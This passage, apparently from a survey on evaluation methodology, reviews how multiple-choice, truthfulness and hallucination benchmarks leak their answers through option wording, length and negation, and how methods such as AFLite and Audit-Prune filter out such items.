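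When a model tried to infer the missing question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Llama 2's guesses matched much less often, and the researchers take the newer model's matches as evidence that choices-only success often involves real skill.

Shallow cues sometimes worked. One ARC item asks which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine on the grounds that it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a correct answer. Gemini switched to the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other three had to do with heating or preserving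 food. This is only one item, but the switch is what we'd expect if the model was picking the odd one out.

### Whether the explanations are reliable

A model's written reasoning may not describe what actually determined its answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked for this in three ways. Models usually gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from an explanation which option the model had chosen. When the researchers altered 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the right option or inserting "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

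These checks rule out some obvious failures, but they are weak evidence of why a model chose an answer. A model can give the same answer twice for different reasons, and its explanation can support the chosen option without being the reason for the choice. A model that mentions a cue as obvious as "banana" might still fail to mention that the right option was slightly longer or more familiar. The researchers treat the explanations as "soft evidence".

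The match between inferred and original questions has a similar problem. A model that chose "trees" for any reason would probably then suggest a question about renewable resources, since that is what distinguishes trees from oil, coal and aluminium. Its question would then match the original whenever its answer was right. The gap between 83% and 9% therefore doesn't establish that the model inferred the question before choosing the answer. The strategies are also hard to separate, as in the trees example, where looking for the odd one out is a way to infer the question.

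A better test would change the options so that a suspected cue points to a wrong answer while the original question is still as easy to infer. The car-engine edit comes close, but the researchers offered it as an illustration and didn't repeat it across a benchmark.

### Counting shortcuts after removing inferred questions

If inferring the question is legitimate, choices-only accuracy overstates how many items are faulty. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower measure in *BenchMarker*, counting an item as having a shortcut only if a model picks the right option without seeing the question and infers a question that doesn't match the original. They take a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and use a language model to judge whether the questions match.

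They give an example in which the answer choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and the model doesn't see the question. By their definition, the model has used a shortcut if it chooses the soda can because it is the only drink, but not if it works out that the question is about recycling.

The researchers audited up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the models chose the right option for 83% of items, but only 6% of items counted as having shortcuts after the researchers excluded those with a matching question. The shortcut rate was 12% on MMLU, 23% on SocialIQA (a test of social common sense) and 31% on HellaSwag. Chandak and colleagues also reported 83% on TruthfulQA, but that is a separate result from a fine-tuned classifier.

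The fall from 83% to 6% depends heavily on how a shortcut is defined. If a model uses a cue to choose an option and then invents a question that fits it, the measure misses the shortcut. The measure can also count a lucky guess as a shortcut if the inferred question is wrong. The majority vote reduces the effect of luck, but models with similar training may make the same guesses.

The judge's mistakes also make the 6% only a rough estimate. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with people's decisions on 82% of 271 items (a kappa of 0.61). The researchers deliberately included many flagged items in this sample, so its error rate doesn't carry over directly to a whole benchmark.

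### Inference or memory

A model's ability to infer the question would be less impressive if the question had been in its training data. Balepur and colleagues found no inferred question identical to the original, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out leakage. A model trained on a question could reproduce its meaning without its exact wording.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, interpret the same ability as a sign of memorisation. They gave 12 models only the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%. The researchers think recovering a specific clinical case from its options suggests the model has seen it before.

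The medical rates cover all questions, including those the models answered wrongly. The 83% on ARC covers only correct answers for which the model tried to infer the question, so the results don't conflict. Many medical questions also describe a particular patient, and that description is much harder to guess than the topic of a school science question.

When the models could see the full questions, their accuracy was 7.4 points higher on those they had reconstructed from the options. They may have memorised these questions, or easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Each model answered between 55.9% and 71.0% of all questions correctly but couldn't reconstruct them. Memorised questions are therefore unlikely to account for most of the score, although a model could remember an answer without being able to reconstruct its question.

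Nananukul and Kejriwal say that their method can't distinguish recall from inference. Newly written questions would help to separate them.

### What happens when the model sees the question

As Srikanth and Rudinger argued for NLI, a model that can answer correctly from part of an item may still use the whole item when given it.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options. One pair has the options "the sun" and "the rain", and each is the right answer to one of the questions. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer both times and scores 50%, as in Niven and Kao's balanced test of arguments. To find such pairs, they searched 7,611 questions from six benchmarks for cases where each question's right answer was a distractor for the other. This gave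 them 820 questions without writing new ones.

The researchers compared how 12 models ranked on the original benchmarks and on the paired questions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This means only about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to choices-only shortcuts.

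This is good evidence about the models' ranking but weaker evidence about their scores, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model relied on the options to a similar degree. A more direct measure of that reliance would be how often a model wrongly gives the same answer to both questions in a pair.

*BenchMarker* reports a similar result for ten newer models. Dropping the items flagged for shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking, and GPT-5's accuracy across the benchmarks fell only from 87.8% to 87.7%. But dropping the same number of random items didn't change the ranking either, so this comparison wasn't very sensitive. The models also didn't do consistently better on the flagged items. Averaged across the 12 benchmarks, they got 73% of the flagged items right and 77% of the others. These results give no sign that the shortcuts raised the models' scores, though the flagged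 items could have been harder for other reasons.

On SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored only slightly higher with the question than without it when they answered without written reasoning. Balepur and colleagues accept that these models' ordinary scores may come from choices-only shortcuts. The question helped noticeably more when the models reasoned first.

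The two sides have mostly established different things. Chandak and colleagues have shown that a trained model can often tell right options from wrong ones without the question. A high multiple-choice score therefore doesn't establish that a model could produce the answer itself, which is why they prefer tests with free-form answers. They accept that a model doesn't necessarily use clues in the options when it sees the question. Balepur and the other researchers who defend partial-input success have shown that models can often infer the missing question, so choices-only accuracy is a poor measure of how many items are faulty. They haven't shown that models reach the right answer by inferring the question.

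Neither side has measured how much of a current model's ordinary score comes from clues in the options. The question pairs come closest, but they cover only common-sense benchmarks and models from 2024 or earlier.

### The order of the options

Even when a model sees the whole question, its answer can depend on the order of the options. Hanna and Feng (2026) measured this in *A, B, C, or Stable?* by rotating the options, so that in a four-option question each option appeared once under every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model didn't choose the same option in every rotation.

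They also measured whether a model favours particular answer positions. For each position, they calculated the percentage of questions the model got right when the correct option was there, then took the standard deviation of these percentages. A value near 0 means the model did about equally well wherever the correct option was.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Flip rate on MMLU | Spread across positions on MMLU | Flip rate on ARC |
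|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 points | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 points | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points | 30.0% |

A preference for one letter can't explain most of these flips. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost equally well at every position, yet it changed its answer on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions. When Llama 3.1 reasoned before answering, its spread across positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its flip rate hardly changed. Many flips may happen when a model is unsure and small changes in the prompt are enough to switch its answer. This would also explain why all four models flipped less on ARC, where they were more accurate.

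Order sensitivity is therefore mostly a different problem from an artefact in the options. It makes individual answers less reliable, but it gives a model an undeserved advantage only if the right answers tend to be in the positions it favours. On MMLU, reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered its flip rate by 7.2. All four models are small or inexpensive, so the most capable models of late 2026 may be less sensitive to order.

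Researchers can also correct statistically for language models' preference for certain answer positions. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 items, with separate terms for ability and position preference. It predicted held-out answers better than standard methods that use only whether each answer was right.

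Position and wording can also combine to form an artefact. Of the 1,140 MMLU questions that Hanna and Feng sampled, 78 had an option such as "all of the above". That option was the right answer in 41 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance, and in 37 of those 41 it was option D. Rotating the options removes the link with D but keeps the wording, and it can move "all of the above" to the top of the list, where it makes little sense.

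## Truthfulness and hallucination tests that leak their answers

TruthfulQA shows how hard it is to remove clues to the correct answers from a benchmark. Researchers found such clues in its multiple-choice options, and after its makers replaced the options, researchers found clues in the new ones too.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was designed to test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, but nothing in particular happens. The paper calls this error an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. A model that gets better at predicting human text could therefore get worse at this test, and in 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful.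 The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

### Why the options repeated one another

In the main version of the test, the model writes its own answer and people judge whether it is true. Each question comes with several true and false reference answers to help the judges. Many of these paraphrase one another, because a model can express the same claim in many ways.

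Lin and colleagues also reused the reference answers as multiple-choice options. They calculated how likely the model was to produce each option after reading the question. The model never saw the options together, so it couldn't compare them, and the paraphrases gave little away. Later evaluators often listed all the options in the prompt and asked the model to pick one, which made comparison possible.

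One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. The options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana, and the loss of innocence in children. Weed and marijuana are the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. The right answer is the loss of innocence, which is the only option that isn't about drugs. Someone who had never heard the song could pick it from the options alone.

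In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja measured how well such tricks work. On the 256 questions they analysed, random guessing would get 22.4% right and always choosing the odd one out would get 73%. A second trick eliminates any option that, if true, would make another option true as well. A simple decision tree that applies whichever trick leaves fewer options could reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

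That figure assumes someone applies both tricks perfectly, and it may be slightly too high because of a mistake in the analysis. The decision tree scored 66.6% in a working version, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the options without seeing the question. GPT-4 scored about 60% at its release.

### One true answer and one false one

TruthfulQA's makers responded in the same month, January 2025, with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The new version gives the model only two options, one true and one false, so neither can be the odd one out. They chose false answers that express the misconception in question and, where possible, resemble the true answer in format and length.

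They also checked whether models had exploited the old version. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the new version, and the two sets of scores were closely correlated. They concluded that past results were probably valid.

This rules out heavy use of the trick but not moderate use, because guessing is much easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random. It would score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the new one. If it chose the odd one out whenever it didn't know, and was right 73% of the time, it would score about 89% on the old version, and the makers' check would detect the trick. But if it used the trick on only half of the questions it didn't know, it would score about 79% on the old version, slightly below its 80% on the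 new one.

The new version also contains clues. The small model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on the answers alone picked the true one 83% of the time, though this figure reflects knowledge of the world as well as clues in the wording. Many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements, such as "The US government caused 9/11", which a model with the relevant knowledge can reject without seeing the question.

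### Six features of the wording

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, separated the two by using a classifier with no factual knowledge. Its only inputs are six numbers describing the style of each answer. They trained it on the new version's 790 pairs of answers and tested it on pairs not used in training.

It correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.715. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

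The table shows the average of each feature where Namjoo and colleagues give it, and the AUC after they removed that feature.

| Feature | True answers | False answers | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation | 25% | 6% | 0.714 |
| Number of negations | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.641 |
| Hedges per word ("probably", "often") | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.709 |
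| Average word length | – | – | 0.690 |
| Variety of words | – | – | 0.718 |

The number of negations is the most important feature. Removing the opening-negation feature barely changes the AUC, because the negation count already includes it, but removing both features lowers it to 0.592. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, while "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. The benchmark's makers matched the lengths of true and false answers fairly well, but not their use of negation.

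### When "no" is the right reply

One objection is that these negations belong there, since a negative answer often suits a question about a misconception, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the truthful reply to "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" is "no". As with "not" in natural language inference, the negation is a legitimate part of the meaning but also a cue that models can exploit.

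Most of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA assert that something happens or exists, so a model that tends to deny things will often be right. This mix of questions can make "no" a clue across the benchmark, even if it is the right answer to each question. People also wrongly reject surprising claims that are true, and a test with equal numbers of both kinds of misconception would distinguish a knowledgeable model from one that is merely sceptical.

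The audit doesn't show that prompted models rely on this clue when they read the questions. The clue matters more when researchers use TruthfulQA as training data, because training rewards a classifier for associating negation with truth.

### Hallucination tests

The clues are much stronger in some tests of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false or unsupported statements. In *HaluEval*, a model gets a question and an answer and has to classify the answer as hallucinated or not. To build it, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions and their right answers from HotpotQA, an existing question-answering dataset, and had ChatGPT write the wrong answers.

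HotpotQA's answers are usually a name or a short phrase, such as "Conservative" for a politician's party. The instructions limited ChatGPT's wrong answers to "about 5 more words" than the right ones, but didn't require the lengths to match. ChatGPT also exceeded the limit, with wrong answers averaging 11.2 words and right ones 2.3, according to Namjoo and colleagues.

Their six-feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 on these answers. Without the length and regularity features, its AUC was only 0.544. Turner and Kurzeja got 93.3% accuracy with a single rule that labels any answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination.

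ChatGPT got only 62.59% right when Li and colleagues tested it. They prompted it without training it on the task, so it had little opportunity to learn that long answers were wrong. The length clue therefore doesn't undermine the finding that ChatGPT was bad at this task, but it makes a high score from a detector trained on HaluEval almost meaningless.

Other benchmarks have inherited the problem. HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval, and on these the six-feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.971 without reading the question or the accompanying passage. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes HaluBench as real-world prompts and responses from many fields. The paper kept only the 9,616 items whose answers had at least three tokens, because its scoring methods work better on longer text. Right answers in the HaluEval portion are so short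 that this filter probably removed far more right answers than wrong ones.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 medical questions, each with a right answer and a hallucinated one. The right answers are conclusions from a medical research dataset, and language models wrote the wrong ones. The six-feature AUC is 0.821, while word count alone gives 0.710, so length is only part of the difference. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models.

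In HaluEval and MedHallu, as in the story cloze test, a classifier can learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of whether it is true.

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on other kinds of benchmarks too.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 62.2% | 0.641 |
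| SNLI | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| FEVER | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 50.2% | 0.509 |

They prefer AUC to accuracy because a classifier can get high accuracy without learning anything. For example, three of the four options in each OpenBookQA question are wrong, so a classifier that labels every option wrong is 75% accurate.

A benchmark with a low AUC can still contain clues. SNLI scores only 0.591, although classifiers can predict most of its labels from the hypotheses alone. Namjoo and colleagues designed the six features with TruthfulQA in mind, and the features don't capture the link between the word "sleeping" and the contradiction label.

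### Probes trained on leaky answers

Some hallucination detectors are probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal representation of a text. They hope the representation records whether the text is true. But it also records length and negation, which may be easier for a probe to use when they correlate with the dataset's truth labels.

Namjoo and colleagues tested this with nine models. For each model, they trained one probe on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs and another on 476 pairs they had selected to weaken the six clues. They tested the probes on 131 new pairs with the clues reversed, in which true answers were short and direct, as in "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets," while false ones were longer, opened with a negation and included a hedge.

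The probe on Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, chose the true answer in 26.7% of pairs after training on all of TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the selected pairs. Training on a random 476 pairs gave 24.2%, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine probes. On another 131 pairs, which a language model had written without any attempt to control the clues, none of the nine changed significantly.

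The false answers in the reversed test are often contorted, because they must assert a myth and contain at least two negations. Confusing language could push a probe towards 50%, but it wouldn't explain a score as low as 26.7%. The Llama probe must have systematically favoured the false answers, as it would if it had learned that negation and length indicate truth. Most of the other probes scored closer to 50% or above it, so the evidence about them is weaker. After the better training, the Llama probe scored 45.0%, which is still no better than guessing. This suggests that it became less misleading without learning to recognise truth in these sentences.

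### Scoring detectors on a model's own answers

Many detectors need no training on labelled answers. Semantic entropy, for example, has a model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. To evaluate such a detector, researchers collect a model's answers to a set of questions, label each one right or wrong, and check whether the detector ranks the wrong ones as more suspicious. The length clue can come from these labels.

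Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, examined a common labelling method called ROUGE-L. It compares an answer with a short reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{length of the shared sequence}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

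and an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and the model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The shared sequence is one word long, so the score is 2/(12 + 1), or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model says "23 episodes", the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes.

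Long answers therefore tend to get the label "hallucination" whether or not they are true, so a detector that responds to length scores well. Janiak and colleagues relabelled the same answers by prompting GPT-4o mini to judge whether each one was correct. The table gives AUCs for a small Mistral model's answers to questions that people had typed into Google.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
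|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore (variation in the model's internal states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With the ROUGE-L labels, answer length beat all six detectors the researchers compared. With the better labels, every score in the table fell, and semantic entropy's fell least. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. This added no information but raised one AUC based on ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

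Length still predicted errors to some extent after the relabelling, so this model's wrong answers did tend to be longer, and a detector may reasonably use that. Janiak and colleagues also cite HaluEval's long wrong answers as a sign of a fundamental link between wordiness and hallucination. This is poor evidence because the difference in length mostly comes from HotpotQA's short answers and the instructions given to ChatGPT, and so reveals little about how models behave when they make mistakes on their own.

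Using a language model to label the answers doesn't completely solve the problem. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human labels for 900 answers, a third of them to TruthfulQA questions. Two people agreed with each other much more closely (a kappa of 0.81) than any automatic method agreed with a person.

Disagreements often arose because a claim can be true without being supported by the reference. If the reference is just "1813", the claim that Jane Austen wrote the book is true but unsupported, and a judge looking for support will call it a hallucination. For most combinations of judge and answering model, telling the judge to look for false claims instead improved its agreement with people. Answers with extra correct details are usually longer, so a judge told to look for support could bring back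 much of the length clue that Janiak and colleagues found in ROUGE-L.

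## Removing the items that give themselves away

If a classifier can identify the items that leak their answers, a benchmark's makers can use it to remove or replace them. Researchers call this adversarial filtering.

### SWAG

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test of common sense with 113,000 questions. Most questions start from two consecutive video captions. The model reads the first caption and the subject of the second, then chooses how the second continues. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". One wrong ending is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

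A language model wrote the wrong endings, so they don't contain crowd workers' habits. But a classifier might learn to recognise machine-written text instead. To prevent this, the researchers generated 1,023 candidate endings per question and chose among them as follows:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
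3. In each test question, find generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and replace two of them with unused candidates that it rates higher.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then threw out generated endings that were gibberish or that they preferred to the real one.

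At first this seemed to work. fastText, which had done well on SNLI without the premises, got only 29% on SWAG, where random guessing gets 25%. The best model at the time scored 59%, and people scored 88%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, and BERT soon reached 86%.

### HellaSwag

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how BERT had answered SWAG's questions. BERT scored 86.7% when given the whole question and 74.8% when given only the endings, so the endings still contained strong clues.

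The researchers then ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. These endings differed so much from human ones that BERT could usually tell them apart, whichever ones the filter selected. When the endings came from GPT, a better language model from OpenAI, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering therefore needs a good generator as well as a good classifier.

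HellaSwag uses GPT to write endings and BERT to filter them, and it adds how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions. At first, people chose the right ending for only 60% of the filtered captions. An ending can fool a classifier because it is a good answer, and the filter doesn't separate such endings from wrong ones. Crowd workers replaced the plausible endings over several rounds, which raised people's accuracy on the captions to 94% but also made the questions easier for BERT. On the finished benchmark, people scored 95.6% and the largest BERT model scored 47.3%.

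That low score partly reflects the choice of filter. The largest BERT model scored 63% on a version of the WikiHow questions filtered with a smaller BERT model.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers and retrains its classifier in every round. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, which takes less computation. It deletes whole items and uses only simple classifiers.

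They wanted a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles written by experts. In one puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too large", and the model has to work out what "it" means. In the twin puzzle the last word is "small", which changes the answer. Crowd workers wrote similar twins for WinoGrande, and about 53,000 questions passed a check by other workers. AFLite then did the following:

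1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard them.
2. Use this model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings of 10,000 random questions, and record its predictions for all the others. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
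4. Give each question a predictability score.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, but only if they score at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The predictability score of question $i$ is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of predictions for } i}$$

In the first round, each question is left out of the training sample in about 50 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers get it right in 40 of those, the question scores 0.8 and is a candidate for deletion. Guessing between two options would score about 0.5.

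*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as an approximation to finding the subset, of at least some minimum size, on which classifiers using these embeddings do worst on held-out items. Checking every subset is impossible because there are exponentially many. But a classifier's expected accuracy is the average of the items' predictability scores, so deleting the highest-scoring items is a sensible shortcut. The scores need recalculating because each deletion changes how predictable the remaining items are.

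AFLite kept 12,282 of WinoGrande's questions. To measure its effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. AFLite reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting random questions left it at 2.51 and filtering by PMI at 2.42. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test and people scored 94.0%.

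In one deleted pair of questions, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other, and the task is to decide which toys "them" refers to. A model can answer both by matching the positive word to the toys the monkey likes and the negative word to the toys he ignores. Sakaguchi and colleagues call this a dataset-specific bias. PMI would miss it because neither "exciting" nor "dull" has to be more strongly associated with one toy than the other. But a person might reason in much the same way, since excitement is a good reason to play with something. The filter can therefore remove sound questions because many others follow the same pattern.

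### AFLite on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI with 64 splits, 50,000 training items per split, up to 10,000 deletions per round and the same threshold of 0.75. This reduced the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. The table compares the reduced set with a random sample of the same size.

| | Original SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
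| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Filtering removed much of what a model could learn from the hypotheses alone. Le Bras and colleagues also treat the new scores as better estimates of what models can do, which is harder to accept. The filter chose items that were hard to predict from RoBERTa's own embeddings, so RoBERTa was bound to do badly. It scored 71.4% when they filtered with BERT's embeddings instead and 78.9% when they used an older model's, so none of these scores measures its real ability at inference.

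People's accuracy also fell by about 10 points, which nearly doubled their error rate. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are simply easy. For example, it deleted a valid item whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles".

Wrong labels probably contribute too. The filter keeps mislabelled items because classifiers that predict the right label score low on them. One item it kept has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its label is neutral, but many people would choose entailment.

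Filtering can also create new artefacts. The filtered SNLI has many more neutral items than contradictions, which makes "neutral" a better guess. In WinoGrande, AFLite sometimes deleted only one of a pair of twin questions, although the pairs were meant to stop single words from giving away the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half, and adds that many of the questions don't meet the original challenge's criteria.

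Gardner and colleagues object to deleting a whole item because of one feature. Almost all of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs with "nobody" are contradictions. Reducing contradictions to a third of these pairs by deletion alone would leave only about 20 pairs, and the word would almost disappear from the dataset.

### Audit-Prune

A more recent method deletes items because of specific, readable features instead of an embedding. Namjoo and colleagues developed Audit-Prune to remove the clues they had found in the two-option version of TruthfulQA. It uses the same six features of style as their audit and gives each pair of answers the score

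$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f} \cdot \overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is how much the true answer in pair $i$ exceeds the false one on feature $f$, in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the same difference between the averages for all true and all false answers, and $\beta_f$ is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on the dataset. The last factor is 1 if the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise.

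Suppose the true answer in a pair has two standard deviations more negations than the false one, and the classifier's weight for negation is 0.8. Negation then adds 1.6 to the score. If the true answer is also shorter, length adds nothing, because true answers in TruthfulQA are usually longer.

Audit-Prune deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUC above this limit. It kept 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Retraining matters because deleting pairs in the order of their original scores never brought the AUC below 0.583.

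AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 when it kept the same number of pairs. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it directly targets the six features the AUC is based on. Both methods could leave clues that those features don't capture.

Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether pruning changed how 14 open models ranked. The rank correlation between the pruned and full benchmarks was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. About 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation, so the change could easily be due to chance. The new ranking could also be an improvement, if some models had benefited from the clues more than others.

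### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply a similar idea to benchmarks with images or videos. A model should need the image or video to answer, so they test how well it can learn to answer from the text alone. They split the test set into five parts, fine-tune the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it.

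Comparing these scores with the same model's scores before fine-tuning helps separate patterns in the test set from general knowledge. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the model receives no pictures.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (questions about objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
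| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Programs generated the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, and the answers follow obvious patterns. The answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is 2. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions about whether books or another object is closer.

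On MMMU, by contrast, fine-tuning barely changed Qwen2-7B's score, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to knowledge from its general training.

Their automatic pruning method deletes the highest-scoring questions in batches and reruns the test after each batch. But they produced the cleaned version of VSI-Bench they released using hand-written rules for each type of question, which removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They measured the effect with a video model they had fine-tuned on similar questions.

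| Version of VSI-Bench | With the video | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Cleaned by hand-written rules | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Deleting the same number of questions at random left the average difference at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. Automatic pruning within each question type increased the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, pruning did no better than random deletion, as expected if the test set has few patterns to remove.

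The cleaned VSI-Bench no longer measures quite the same mix of skills, because the rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore don't offer it as a direct replacement for the original. They also didn't repeat the stress test on it, so they can't rule out new patterns.

### Filtered benchmarks that models soon solved

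Filtering didn't keep benchmarks difficult for long. Zellers and colleagues had estimated that, unless methods improved, models would need a billion hours on a single graphics card to match people on HellaSwag. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that the best score rose from 47% to 93% within about two years. The best score on WinoGrande rose from 79% to 90%. All these scores are from 2022 or earlier.

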